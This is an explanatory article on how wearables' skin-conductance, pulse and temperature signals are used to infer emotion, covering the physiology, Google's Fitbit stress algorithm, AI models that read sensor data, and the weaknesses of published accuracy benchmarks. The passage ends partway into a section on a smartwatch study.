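# Inferring emotion from wearable body signals: privacy, consent and AI systems that read affect

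## What do wearables measure, and what has it to do with emotion?

Smartwatches, wristbands and rings record signals from the wearer's body, such as pulse, skin temperature and the electrical conductance of the skin. Software can use these signals to estimate whether the wearer is calm, stressed or excited. Such an estimate is an affect inference, meaning a conclusion about a person's emotional state that software draws from data the person did not provide as a statement of how they felt. Psychologists have studied the bodily side of emotion since the nineteenth century, but sensors that people wear all day and AI systems that can read them are much more recent.

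Suppose a user has linked her watch to an AI assistant. The assistant asks how her day went, and she types "I'm fine". Over the same few minutes, the watch records a steady rise in skin conductance, which mostly reflects sweating, and the assistant has access to the reading. What can the system know about her feelings from that rise? And should it use the reading at all, when she chose to write two words and may never have agreed to reveal anything more? Both answers depend on what the sensor measures.

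### From the 1880s to the wristband

In 1888 the French neurologist Charles Féré passed a direct current through the skin and saw its resistance fall after emotional stimulation. A year later the physiologist Ivan Tarchanoff, working in Russia, found that emotion changed the skin's voltage even without an outside current. Aldosky and Bari (2025), in *Could electrodermal activity detect emotions soon?*, credit both men with the discovery and think they probably didn't know of each other's work. By 1906 Carl Jung and his colleagues were using the effect to gauge patients' emotional sensitivity in word-association tests, and polygraphs later used the same measurement.

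For decades the equipment mostly stayed in the laboratory. In 1997 Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT, published *Affective Computing*, which gave its name to the study of computers that recognise or respond to emotion. The hardware later shrank. *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* (Posada-Quintero and Chon, 2020) describes a glove with conductive fabric, a wrist sensor for long recordings and a prototype ring. In 2014 Picard and four co-authors presented the Empatica E3, a wireless multi-sensor wearable. A later Empatica wristband, the E4, became one of the most common devices in stress research. *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement* (Peeters, Dirks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company discontinued the E4 in 2025 and introduced the EmbracePlus as its successor.

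### How skin conductance works

Electrodermal activity (EDA) means changes in the skin's electrical properties, which are caused mostly by sweat glands. The sympathetic nervous system is the branch of the involuntary nervous system that readies the body for action. Its nerve endings release a chemical messenger, acetylcholine, onto the eccrine glands, which produce watery sweat over most of the body. The sweat rises in the glands' ducts and conducts electricity because it contains dissolved salts. Posada-Quintero and Chon compare the ducts to variable resistors wired in parallel, because current passes more easily as more ducts fill and as the sweat in them rises. The parasympathetic branch, which slows the body down at rest, does not reach the glands, so EDA is an unusually direct measure of sympathetic activity.

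Most devices apply a small fixed voltage across two electrodes and measure the current. Conductance is current divided by voltage, G = I/V. For skin, the convenient unit is the microsiemens (µS), a millionth of a siemens. At 0.2 volts, skin with a conductance of 5 µS carries a current of one microampere.

The resulting trace combines a slow component with a fast one. The slow component, the skin conductance level, drifts over tens of seconds to minutes and typically lies between 2 and 20 µS, according to *Feasibility of Electrodermal Activity and Photoplethysmography Data Acquisition at the Foot*. The fast component consists of skin conductance responses, which are quick rises above that level, each followed by a decline. A response begins 1 to 5 seconds after a stimulus such as a sudden noise and takes another 0.5 to 5 seconds to peak. Analysts usually discard rises below 0.04 or 0.05 µS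 because movement or electrical noise could have caused them. Responses also occur with no identifiable trigger. For the user who typed "I'm fine", a single response could be a reaction to the assistant's question, to her own reply, or to a message that arrived from someone else a few seconds earlier.

Electrode placement affects the electrodermal signal considerably. *Electrodermal Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations* (Gamboa, Varandas and colleagues, 2025) cites densities of 600 to 700 eccrine glands per square centimetre on the palms and soles, against 181 on the forehead, 64 on the back and 20 on the chest. Glands on the palm also have more to do with grip than with cooling, and they respond more to psychological events than to heat. The wrist has fewer glands, and cooling sweat affects its signal more. In one experiment the paper reviews, people looked at emotional pictures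 and did stressful arithmetic while sensors recorded from the fingers and several other places, and the wrist gave the lowest conductance levels. But another experiment, with 115 participants, ranked the wrist second only to the foot as a substitute for the fingers. Gland density does not fully explain the differences between sites, since in the team's own test of 25 people the chest followed the finger signal better than the forehead did, with an average correlation of 0.33 for the slow component against roughly zero.

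Two sensors on the same wrist can give very different readings of skin conductance. Peeters and colleagues placed an EmbracePlus wristband, which has dry steel electrodes, about a centimetre from a research sensor with gel electrodes. Volunteers then did breathing exercises, a fast colour-naming test and a walk along a virtual plank 80 storeys up. Across 41 usable pairs of recordings, the mean correlation between the two signals was only 0.30. During the first breathing exercise, the median conductance level was 0.11 µS on the wristband and 1.99 µS on the research sensor. Both devices registered a response to the plank walk on all four measures the team calculated, but the wristband registered a response to the milder colour test on only two. An absolute reading from a wristband therefore means little by itself, but a large change from the wearer's own baseline is more informative, at least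 as evidence that the sympathetic nervous system has become more active.

### Pulse and skin temperature

Wearables rarely rely on EDA alone, and many consumer watches have no EDA sensor. The EmbracePlus combines an EDA sensor with a pulse sensor, a thermometer and a motion sensor, according to *Immersive virtual reality for reducing public speaking anxiety in students*. The pulse sensor uses photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures blood volume under the skin with light. A diode shines light, usually green, into the wrist, and a detector measures how much returns. Each heartbeat sends in more blood, which absorbs more of the light. The time between these pulses gives the heart rate, so a steady gap of 800 milliseconds means 75 beats a minute. Movement disturbs the measurement. *Assessing Day-to-Day Emotion Dynamics Within the Whole Family* reports that when the wearer moves little, heart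 rates from the E4 are comparable to those from an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity.

Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the gaps between successive heartbeats. One common measure, RMSSD, takes the difference between each gap and the next, squares these differences, averages them and takes the square root. Gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give about 54 milliseconds. HRV tends to fall when control of the heart shifts toward the sympathetic nervous system, so researchers use it as a rough index of strain. However, versions that split the variation into frequencies typically need at least five minutes of steady recording. Spanodimitriou, Ejaz and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, found that several wearable studies used sliding windows of only two to five minutes. Even a window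 that short could miss a brief moment of irritation, which may start and end within it.

Skin temperature can change with emotion because, when a person is tense, sympathetic nerves can narrow the small blood vessels near the surface, which lets the skin cool. Some devices measure it with a contact thermometer. Others, such as the E4, use an infrared sensor, whose reading combines the temperatures of the skin and the surroundings. A cool reading at the wrist may reflect tension or cool surroundings.

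### Arousal, valence and the hot room

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its position on two axes: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is, from calm to excited. In James Russell's circumplex model of affect, the axes cross at right angles to form four quadrants, which *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* links to bodily states. Joy and excitement have high arousal and positive valence, while fear, anger and stress have high arousal and negative valence. Serenity and sadness both have low arousal. Joy and fear therefore differ widely in valence but are close in arousal, and both come with sympathetic activation.

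Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008), in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*, found that skin conductance varied with a picture's arousal but not with its valence. They showed 27 students 96 photographs for six seconds each, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, while sensors on the palm recorded skin conductance. Earlier ratings put the pleasant and unpleasant sets at about the same arousal, well above the neutral set. The most arousing pleasant and unpleasant pictures raised skin conductance equally, and both raised it more than neutral pictures did. Emotional pictures with lower arousal ratings did not differ from neutral ones.

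Heart rate did vary slightly with valence. It slowed by an average of 1.76 beats a minute during unpleasant pictures, compared with 0.87 during pleasant and 0.81 during neutral ones. That difference of less than one beat a minute came from averaging over many pictures, with people sitting in a recliner in a quiet room. Climbing a flight of stairs would change heart rate enough to hide it.

If every emotion had its own bodily pattern, a combination of signals might identify an emotion even where each signal fails alone. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) pooled earlier experiments in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* to test this "fingerprint" hypothesis, and *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that the meta-analysis did not confirm it. In *Variation is the norm*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, who co-wrote the 2018 analysis and is a leading critic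 of the classical view, counts four meta-analyses, covering hundreds of experiments, that found no consistent and specific pattern for different emotions. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* reports that defenders of the classical view attribute the variation to people regulating their emotions, to noise, and to the difficulty of producing intense emotion in a laboratory. That explanation may be right, but a watch still has to work with noisy signals from mild, regulated emotions most of the time. Barrett argues that anger takes different bodily forms on different occasions, even in one person, though she does not regard bodily responses as random.

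A hot room can produce much the same readings as fear or joy, because heat makes people sweat, raises heart rate and lowers HRV. Spanodimitriou and colleagues reviewed 117 studies that used body-worn sensors to examine how people experience heat and cold. Thirty of them measured EDA, and 17 of those used Empatica wristbands, the same family of devices that stress researchers favour. Sweating often starts before a person notices discomfort, so the user who typed "I'm fine" may have been telling the truth while a warming room changed the readings.

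### What else moves the signals

Heat is one of many things besides emotion that can change skin conductance. Posada-Quintero and Chon trace skin conductance responses to several control centres in the brain, which handle temperature, gross movement, fine motor control and attention as well as emotion, and all act on the same sweat glands. Mental arithmetic can therefore raise skin conductance in someone who has no particular feelings about it, and a deep breath can also set off a response. Exercise raises both sweating and pulse. Aldosky and Bari add humidity, caffeine, age, gender and mental health conditions such as depression to the list of influences.

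Laboratories mostly control these influences by excluding them. Gamboa and colleagues accepted only volunteers who had taken no caffeine for three hours and who used medication only occasionally, if at all. Peeters and colleagues excluded people on drugs that could alter their stress response, such as beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and controlled the room's temperature. Ordinary wearers drink coffee, take prescriptions and run for the bus. A motion sensor can detect the running and a thermometer may detect some of the heat, but the usual wrist sensors do not detect caffeine or medication.

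Poor fit can cause errors even when the body has not changed. A loosely worn E4 wristband gives invalid data, according to Bartolomé-Tomás, Sánchez-Reolid and colleagues (2020), in *Arousal Detection in Elderly People from Electrodermal Activity Using Musical Stimuli*. Pressure on the device, for instance from leaning on it, can also distort the trace. Some errors combine poor contact with real physiology. When *A standardized validity assessment protocol for physiological signals from wearable technology* compared an E4 with a conventional device, the wristband picked up a strong social stressor but read too high while participants sang and afterwards. The suggested explanation is that singing warmed the participants, and the heat escaped more slowly under the wristband because it covers more skin than a finger sensor.

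### Self-report as the yardstick

To find out whether a signal is related to feeling, researchers usually compare it with self-report, which is what people say or enter about their own state. Bartolomé-Tomás and colleagues played 40 older people in Spain eight one-minute pieces of music in styles familiar from their youth. After each piece, the listeners rated their arousal on a row of manikins, simple figures that represent different degrees of activation. The researchers then tested how well software could predict those ratings from skin conductance.

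Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) applies the method in daily life by asking people short self-report questions several times a day. *The temporal dynamics of dissociation* describes a planned study in which participants wear a wristband throughout, and the analysis pairs each answer with five minutes of clean EDA from just before it. The short gap between signal and answer limits memory errors, but most of the day is left unlabelled because nobody will answer questions every five minutes.

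Self-report is imperfect. People misremember, lack a word for what they feel, or give an answer just to end the conversation, and one person's "6 out of 10" may be another's 4. *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables* presents electrodermal activity (EDA) as a way around these limits, because it is continuous and does not depend on what the person is aware of. *Arousal, valence, and the uncanny valley* is more cautious, arguing that bodily measures do not replace self-reports because both are part of describing an emotional response. The evidence fits this second position better, since EDA does not show whether a feeling is pleasant and a person can usually say. But software that learns from people's ratings also learns their mistakes, and when a watch's readings conflict with the wearer's "I'm fine", there is usually no third measurement to show which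 is wrong.

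## How does software turn a skin or pulse signal into a claim about feelings?

To turn a body signal into an emotional label, software usually cleans the recording, cuts it into short pieces and reduces each piece to a set of numbers, called features, such as the mean heart rate. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, then assigns each set of features a label such as "stressed" or "calm". Irfan, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing*, applied these steps to electrocardiograms from a public dataset. They filtered out electrical hum and slow drift, cut the traces into ten-second pieces, kept 13 features and trained classifiers to separate positive from negative emotions. Average accuracy was 95.59% when the training data included other pieces from the same people, and 69.92% on new people. Part of that gap may have little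 to do with emotion, because each file held one person in one emotional state, so a classifier could label a piece correctly by matching it to other pieces of the same recording.

Google's Fitbit Body Response algorithm uses the same steps on a commercial smartwatch, the Fitbit Sense 2. Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues at Google described each step and tested the result in *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025).

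### From the sensors to a score

For each minute, the algorithm uses 14 values: mean heart rate, nine measures of heart rate variability (HRV), and the level and slope of both skin conductance and skin temperature. Each HRV measure covers five minutes of heartbeats, and the software discards it if valid beats fill less than a fifth of that time or if a gap exceeds ten seconds. The software also smooths skin conductance over five minutes, which removes most of the quick responses and leaves the slow level. A brief reaction to an assistant's question would therefore largely disappear.

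Exercise, water and a loose strap can all produce readings that look like arousal, so the software tries to remove the minutes they affect:

- **Exercise.** A separate classifier uses the motion sensor to estimate the probability that the wearer is exercising. At 80% the software drops the heart rate. At 90% it also drops skin conductance if the reading is well above its average over ten minutes.
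- **Water.** Washing hands or showering wets the electrodes. The software looks for rising conductance together with large swings in the watch's air-pressure sensor.
- **Loose wear.** If the electrodes lose contact for at least half of a minute, the software drops that minute and the next five.

These filters do not cover a hot room or a strong coffee.

The software next adjusts for differences between people. For each signal, it subtracts the wearer's own mean and divides by the wearer's standard deviation, a measure of how much the signal usually varies: z = (x − mean) / SD. If one person's heart rate averages 70 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 8, a reading of 86 gives z = 2, which is unusually high for that person. For someone who averages 85 with a standard deviation of 10, the same reading gives z = 0.1. The classifier receives both the original and the adjusted values, 28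 in all. In the study, each person's mean and standard deviation came from a full week of data, which a new watch would not yet have.

A single minute of data shows little about change, so the software uses the current minute and the 30 before it. It summarises each signal over those 31 minutes with features such as the median, the number of peaks and the slope of a fitted line. The team computed 206 features per signal and kept the 20 most informative for each of four groups: heart rate, heart rate variability, skin conductance and temperature.

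A logistic regression then combines the features. It multiplies each one by a weight learned in training, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of zero gives 0.5, the usual cut-off. Google raised the cut-off to 0.72, which requires a score of about 0.94, because its tests found that users preferred fewer false alarms. Finally, the software discards alarms shorter than three minutes and joins any that are less than five minutes apart.

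Signals often drop out in daily life. The team could not measure HRV reliably in 38.9% of minutes, or heart rate in 9.8%, so it trained three versions of the model: one using only conductance and temperature, one adding heart rate, and one adding both heart rate and HRV. The watch runs the fullest version the available signals allow.

### What the model learned to call stress

The training data came from the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory procedure in which people do a mock job interview and then surprise mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges. The 45 volunteers took the test by video call because of the pandemic, facing a recording of three interviewers that appeared to be live. The test raised their stress, which they rated much higher just after the tasks than at the end of the recovery period.

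Researchers using this test normally label the preparation and the tasks as stress and the rest periods as no stress. Google's team instead inspected the signals and hand-labeled minutes as stress if they looked like a burst of arousal, regardless of phase. They marked 74 episodes, covering 1,028 of the 2,513 minutes. A volunteer could therefore be labeled as stressed while resting quietly, and feeling dreadful in the interview would not count as stress without a visible bodily response.

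The team used a leave-one-subject-out test, which scores the model on each person after training it only on data from the others. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model found 75% of the minutes marked as stress (a sensitivity of 0.75) and correctly passed over 71% of the other minutes (a specificity of 0.71). Raising the cut-off to 0.72 increased specificity to 0.90 but reduced sensitivity to 0.42. These figures measure agreement with the researchers' reading of the same signals, so they reflect the volunteers' feelings only indirectly.

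A model trained on the conventional labels had a higher balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) than the one trained on the hand labels, 0.79 against 0.73, so the hand labels did not inflate the score. The team rejected the conventional-label model because it had mostly learned slow differences between the phases of the test, and they wanted to detect the onset of arousal. That choice is reasonable for an arousal detector, but it does not show how well an alarm matches what the wearer would call stress.

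### A week of daily life

The second test compared the algorithm's results with what people reported. The 45 volunteers and 42 others wore a prototype for a week. They answered five to seven phone prompts a day, rating how stressed they had felt at a given time from 1 to 5 and saying how long it had lasted. Ratings of 3 or more counted as stress. A daily email also listed periods when their skin conductance had risen the day before and asked whether the cause was stress, heat or exertion, humidity, or unknown.

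An older algorithm based on heart rate triggered some of the phone prompts, and rises in skin conductance triggered the email questions, so the signals helped to choose the moments that people were asked about. The test covered 39,675 minutes, about seven and a half hours per person, and was not a random sample of the week.

The complete algorithm had an accuracy of 0.85, meaning that it gave the right answer for 85% of the minutes. Sensitivity was 0.47 and specificity 0.91. Precision, the share of flagged minutes that were labelled stressed, was also 0.47. Together these figures imply how common stress was in the data. If p is the share of minutes labelled stressed, the algorithm correctly flags 0.47p of all minutes and wrongly flags 0.09(1 − p), so:

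0.47p / (0.47p + 0.09(1 − p)) = 0.47

Solving this gives p ≈ 0.145, or about 14.5% of minutes. The table applies that share to 10,000 minutes. Its figures are calculated from the published ones, with rounding, and do not appear in the study.

| | Labelled stressed | Labelled not stressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm reports stress | 682 | 770 | 1,452 |
| Algorithm reports no stress | 768 | 7,780 | 8,548 |
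| Total | 1,450 | 8,550 | 10,000 |

The algorithm gets 682 + 7,780 = 8,462 minutes right, which is about 85%. A program that never reported stress would get all 8,550 unstressed minutes right, so it would also score about 85% without detecting any stress. Accuracy is a poor guide when one answer is much more common than the other. The table also shows that the algorithm misses just over half of the stressed minutes, and that just over half of the minutes it flags are false alarms.

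Balanced accuracy is fairer, because a program that never reported stress would score only 0.5. The algorithm scored 0.69, but random alarms would also score above 0.5 because the scoring was lenient. People can't say exactly when stress began, so the team accepted any alarm within ten minutes of a reported episode and counted the whole episode as detected, even if the alarm lasted three minutes and the episode an hour. To measure the effect of this leniency, the team shuffled the alarms at random within each person's day 1,000 times and rescored them. The shuffled alarms had an average balanced accuracy of 0.63. The real alarms did significantly better, so the signals contain some information about reported stress, but the margin was 0.06.

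All the participants were Google employees in the United States, and the study excluded regular tobacco users and anyone who reported a psychiatric condition. The algorithm might do better or worse with other people, including those with anxiety disorders, for whom a stress alarm could matter more.

Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues also acknowledge that a positive event can resemble stress in these signals. When the Sense 2 detects a response, it prompts the wearer to log a mood, with both positive and negative options.

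### Models pretrained on sensor archives

Labels take work to collect, because someone has to induce the stress or ask about it. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. A model first learns the general structure of the signals from a large unlabelled archive, and researchers then fit a small classifier on top with the labelled examples they have.

Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, gathered about 23,000 hours of electrodermal activity (EDA) data from 731 people across 29 public datasets and used 20 of the datasets to pretrain a model called UME. The training procedure makes two differently distorted copies of a one-minute stretch of signal, for instance by imitating a loose sensor. It then adjusts the model until both copies yield similar codes, each a list of 64 numbers, while other stretches yield different ones. This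 stage uses no emotion labels.

The gains for emotion were modest. In one dataset, a classifier using UME's codes separated stress from calm in new people with a balanced accuracy of 0.60, against 0.64 for features designed by experts. Only one valence task had any method that beat guessing, and its classifier had already trained on earlier data from the same people. Alchieri and colleagues think that the methods are close to the limit of what these signals contain, and that stress and valence may be only weakly identifiable from EDA without context.

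Training on much more data may help software detect conditions that last for weeks. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of records totalling more than one trillion minutes from five million people. When combined with simple classifiers, SensorFM beat conventional features on 34 of 35 prediction tasks, eight of which concerned mental health, such as estimating a person's score on a depression questionnaire. But its input consists of one-minute summaries, which lose the variation between individual heartbeats, and the researchers caution that modelling differences across a population does not forecast changes within one person. Predicting who has a high depression score is also a different task from identifying how someone felt at a particular moment.

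### Language models that read wearable data

A language model can receive the readings as text, alongside other information about the wearer. *BALMS* (2026), a benchmark for mental health sensing, includes a typical prompt that lists two weeks of step counts, calories, resting heart rates and minutes of sleep, with gaps where data is missing. The prompt also contains the user's age, sex, height and a mood rating of 3 out of 5, followed by a request for a stress score. The resting heart rate in that example varies by less than three beats a minute over the two weeks, so it gives the model little information for estimating stress.

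Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction*, tested prompts of this kind on three small models that run on a phone or tablet. Their data came from 16 people who wore a Fitbit for five months and rated their own stress from 1 to 5. The models estimated the day's rating without training on these people's data. Each prompt contained between a day and a month of data, either as raw lists or as summaries (mean, spread, minimum and maximum).

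The best combination was Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, given a summary of one day's sensor data. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale, while the best conventional classifier, trained on labelled examples, was off by 0.56 with the same kind of data. Extending the summary to two weeks raised the language model's error to 0.55. The comparison did not include a program that always answered 3, the rating the prompt described as normal. If most ratings were 3, that program would have a small error too, just as one that never reports stress scores well on Google's data.

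Written context can supply some of what the sensors lack. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a companion chatbot that estimated emotions from their accounts of everyday events, without a wearable. Over 1,093 sessions, its estimates matched users' own ratings more closely for valence than for arousal. Skin conductance tracks arousal better than valence, so it makes sense to combine the two. A calendar entry for a job interview could also help explain a rise in heart rate, though it would not show how the interview felt.

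In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a person's own words can add to smartphone data such as movement and screen use. The study did not use body signals. They tested language-model agents on past records from 50 cancer survivors. The agents' balanced accuracy at predicting whether a person wanted to change their emotional state rose from 0.651 to 0.743 when they also received the person's current diary entry.

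In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two chatbots in a four-week trial with 60 adults. Half used a chatbot that combined Oura ring data with summaries of earlier chats, and half used one that drew only on earlier chats. Participants were not randomly assigned. Average scores on a 40-point stress questionnaire fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the ring group had started with higher scores.

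Users praised the chatbot's personalisation more often in the ring group (44.4% against 14.3%), but that doesn't establish that it read their feelings correctly. In the study without a wearable, Quan and colleagues found that how well people felt understood had little relation to the numerical error of the estimates.

### Where the measurement becomes a claim

The MEM-STRESS chatbot keeps its information in three layers. The first stores about 160 readings and summaries a day. The second compares the latest day with the wearer's own average and describes each difference in a sentence, for example that a reading rose by a certain percentage. Anyone with access to the ring data could check both layers. In the third, a language model writes a cautious description of what the changes may mean for the person. This description goes beyond measurements of the body to make a claim about the person's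 state, which the ring data alone cannot confirm.

In Body Response, researchers labelled certain signal patterns as "stress" before the watch reached any customer. The logistic regression estimates how likely a given minute is to deserve that label. Calling the result "stress" rather than "arousal", which is closer to the measurement, adds a claim about how the wearer experiences the moment.

Whether a language model interprets body signals as emotion can depend on an instruction in its prompt. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo features of heart rate and pupil size during conversations and asked four researchers to judge whether its replies adapted to the user's emotion. When the model had both the data and an instruction to use it, the judges saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements. With the data alone, they saw it in only 7, with the instruction alone,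 in 38, and with neither, in 18. Newer models may behave differently. Wei and colleagues point out that the result shows a change in the replies, not that the model inferred emotions accurately.

A conversation from the ring study shows how an accurate reading can lead to an unsupported claim. One participant blamed themselves for a few unproductive days. The chatbot had data showing more activity than usual, lower HRV and poorer recovery, and it replied that "it makes sense that your mindset feels more fragile right now". The participant explained that they had used their energy travelling with a partner. The ring had recorded the activity correctly, and the trip explained it, but the chatbot added the claim about a fragile mindset.

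## How well can feelings be inferred in daily life?

Published scores for inferring emotion from wearable signals range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Most of the high scores come from laboratories, where researchers induce stress and often decide beforehand what each task should make people feel. In daily life, the same kinds of signals have so far been only weakly related to the feelings people report.

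### Why laboratory scores are high

WESAD, a popular dataset for testing stress detection, contains recordings from 15 people wearing wrist and chest sensors. They read neutral material, watched funny videos, took the Trier Social Stress Test (the mock interview and mental arithmetic that Google's team also used) and did a guided breathing meditation. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on the wrist data as part of a 19-dataset benchmark. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of a classifier's detections that are correct) with recall (R, the share of true cases it finds): F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A perfect classifier scores 1. On WESAD, the best scores were 0.91 for arousal and 0.98 for valence.

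The labels behind those scores came from the tasks, so a participant bored by the funny videos would still have been labelled as amused. Singh and colleagues counted the stress test and the videos as high arousal, and the reading and meditation as low. For valence, they counted the videos and meditation as positive and the stress test as negative. They also counted the neutral reading as negative, because participants might have been anxious about what was coming.

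A valence score of 0.98 is surprising, since Bradley and colleagues found that skin conductance did not separate pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones and that heart rate barely did. The classifier may only have recognised the tasks. Slow, guided breathing directly changes heart rhythm, and talking to a panel of judges can too. If software can tell which of four tasks a person is doing, it can assign the matching valence label without any information about how pleasant the task felt.

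Another of the 19 datasets, ScientISST MOVE, is an extreme example of this. Its 15 participants ran, jumped, walked, lifted a chair, greeted people and gesticulated. For the benchmark, running and jumping counted as high arousal with negative valence, greeting and gesticulating as high arousal with positive valence, and lifting the chair as low arousal with negative valence. The best F1 scores were 0.88 for arousal and 0.82 for valence, which a classifier could reach by recognizing the physical activity alone.

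Small samples are a further problem. *The ultimate mood ring senses your stress before you* (McRae, November 2026) reported 92% accuracy for a smart ring that detects sweat gland activity with light. A team led by Yasser Khan and Md Farhad Hassan of the University of Southern California published the work in *Science Advances*. The ring shines two near-infrared lights into the finger (*Detecting Human Stress with Light*, Optics & Photonics News, 2026). The light at 960 nanometres responds to the water that sweat brings into the skin, and the light at 1,250 nanometres serves as a reference. The ring needs no electrodes, so it avoids the loss of contact that can affect wristbands. Its signal agreed with a conventional electrode sensor's about 86% of the time, on average.

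That 86% is the ring's accuracy in measuring sweat gland activity, while the 92% is its accuracy in telling stress from relaxation in short tests on six people. Вильтовский's Russian news item, *В США создали умное кольцо, которое определяет уровень стресса с помощью света*, gives fuller results. The ring scored 92.3% against 77.95% for the electrode sensor, and 100% against 74.58% once the team added exercise and heat. A score that rises when the task gets harder usually indicates a small test. Two people also wore the ring for 12 hours, after which its accuracy was 79.55% and the electrode sensor's was 57.35%. The ring may well be the better sensor for long wear, but tests on at most eight volunteers cannot establish how it would perform on the public. The team plans to follow 40 office workers for a year.

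### Nineteen datasets and sixteen models

The benchmark by Singh and colleagues is the broadest comparison of these methods so far. They tested 16 model designs, from simple statistical classifiers to neural networks pretrained on paired signals and text, using electrodermal activity (EDA), photoplethysmography (PPG) or both. They tested each model on people whose data it had not been trained on, and reported the best model for each dataset and signal. The best models' scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.99 for arousal and from 0.30 to 0.98 for valence. Picking the best of many models by their test scores favours models that scored well by chance, so a single model chosen in advance would probably do worse.

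EDA alone gave the highest arousal score in 12 of the 19 datasets, counting one tie. Its lead was modest, with the best published scores averaging about 0.70 for EDA, 0.66 for PPG and 0.68 for the two together. A classifier with plenty of training data should not score lower when given a second useful signal, so the drop suggests that many of these datasets are too small for the number of features used.

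EDA alone also came first for valence in 13 datasets, which seems to contradict the laboratory finding that skin conductance tracks arousal and not pleasantness. The labels may explain this. In several datasets, the benchmark's rules label stressful periods as high arousal and negative valence, and all other periods as low arousal and positive valence, so detecting arousal is enough to get the valence label right. When the task was to distinguish all four combinations of high or low arousal with positive or negative valence, the best score on EmoWear, a set of recordings from 48 people who mostly watched video clips, was 0.29. Random guessing among four equally common answers would give about 0.25.

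F1 scores also depend on which answer counts as the "true case". MAUS, a dataset of 22 people doing memory tasks, shows why this matters. Its easy task counts as low arousal and positive valence, and its harder tasks as high arousal and negative valence, so the two sets of labels are mirror images and one classifier could answer both questions equally well. Yet the best scores were 0.83 for arousal and 0.59 for valence. The likely reason is that each score covers only one of the two classes. High arousal makes up 352 of the 528 segments in MAUS. A program that always answered "high" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 352/528, or 0.67, which gives:

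F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.80

The best model, at 0.83, was only slightly better.

DAPPER is one of the benchmark's few datasets from daily life. Eighty-eight people wore a wristband for five days and answered questions about their feelings six times a day. The best valence score was 0.94, slightly below the 0.95 a program would get by always choosing the most common valence class, which contains 2,694 of the 3,001 segments.

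### The odd result for real-life data

Singh and colleagues also trained models in one kind of setting and tested them in another. They sorted most of the datasets into laboratory, real-life and "constraint" groups. The constraint group covers semi-realistic situations such as online job interviews and exercise sessions. The table gives the best F1 score across the three signal options, with arousal first and valence second.

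| Tested on | Trained on laboratory data | Trained on semi-realistic data | Trained on real-life data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.79 |
| Semi-realistic | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.78 |
| Real life | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.49 / 0.42 |

Models trained on real-life data scored at most 0.49 on other real-life data, but up to 0.79 on laboratory data. Models usually do best on data like those they were trained on. Singh and colleagues attribute the low score to how much everyday recordings vary, and think that varied training data also makes models more robust elsewhere. This may be partly right, but it cannot fully explain the result, because models trained on laboratory data also did worst on laboratory data, and the semi-realistic group shows the same pattern.

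The tests differed within and across settings. Within a setting, the team held out one dataset at a time and used only two models, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) and a small neural network. Across settings, they reported the best result from a longer list of models, including pretrained ones. But the 0.88 for valence in real life came from a random forest, so the choice of models does not fully explain the results either.

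Uneven classes may matter more. DAPPER supplies 3,001 of the 4,282 real-life segments, and about 90% of its valence labels are the same. If the tests across settings pooled all the segments, a model that leaned toward DAPPER's most common label would score well. Holding out one dataset at a time would give the smaller datasets, which have a different balance of labels, much more influence. A pretrained model that had learned from people watching virtual reality videos, and had no further training, scored 0.77 for valence on real-life EDA, while models trained on other real-life EDA scored 0.41. It seems more likely that a skewed test rewarded the pretrained model's most frequent answer than that virtual reality data prepared it better than real-life data would.

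This explanation is an inference from the published counts. Rescoring the models against simple guessing would show whether it is correct. Until someone does that, the 0.49 and the 0.88 are equally weak evidence about whether software can detect everyday emotion.

### Pulse data and intense emotion

Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) compared their models with guessing in *Take it Personally*. Forty-eight people wore a Samsung smartwatch for four weeks, and a phone app occasionally asked whether they had felt an intense emotion a certain number of minutes earlier. The team set aside 24 participants for testing, who had given 3,066 usable answers (1,475 "yes" and 1,591 "no"). For each answer, the models received ten seconds of PPG signal centred on the moment the app had asked about.

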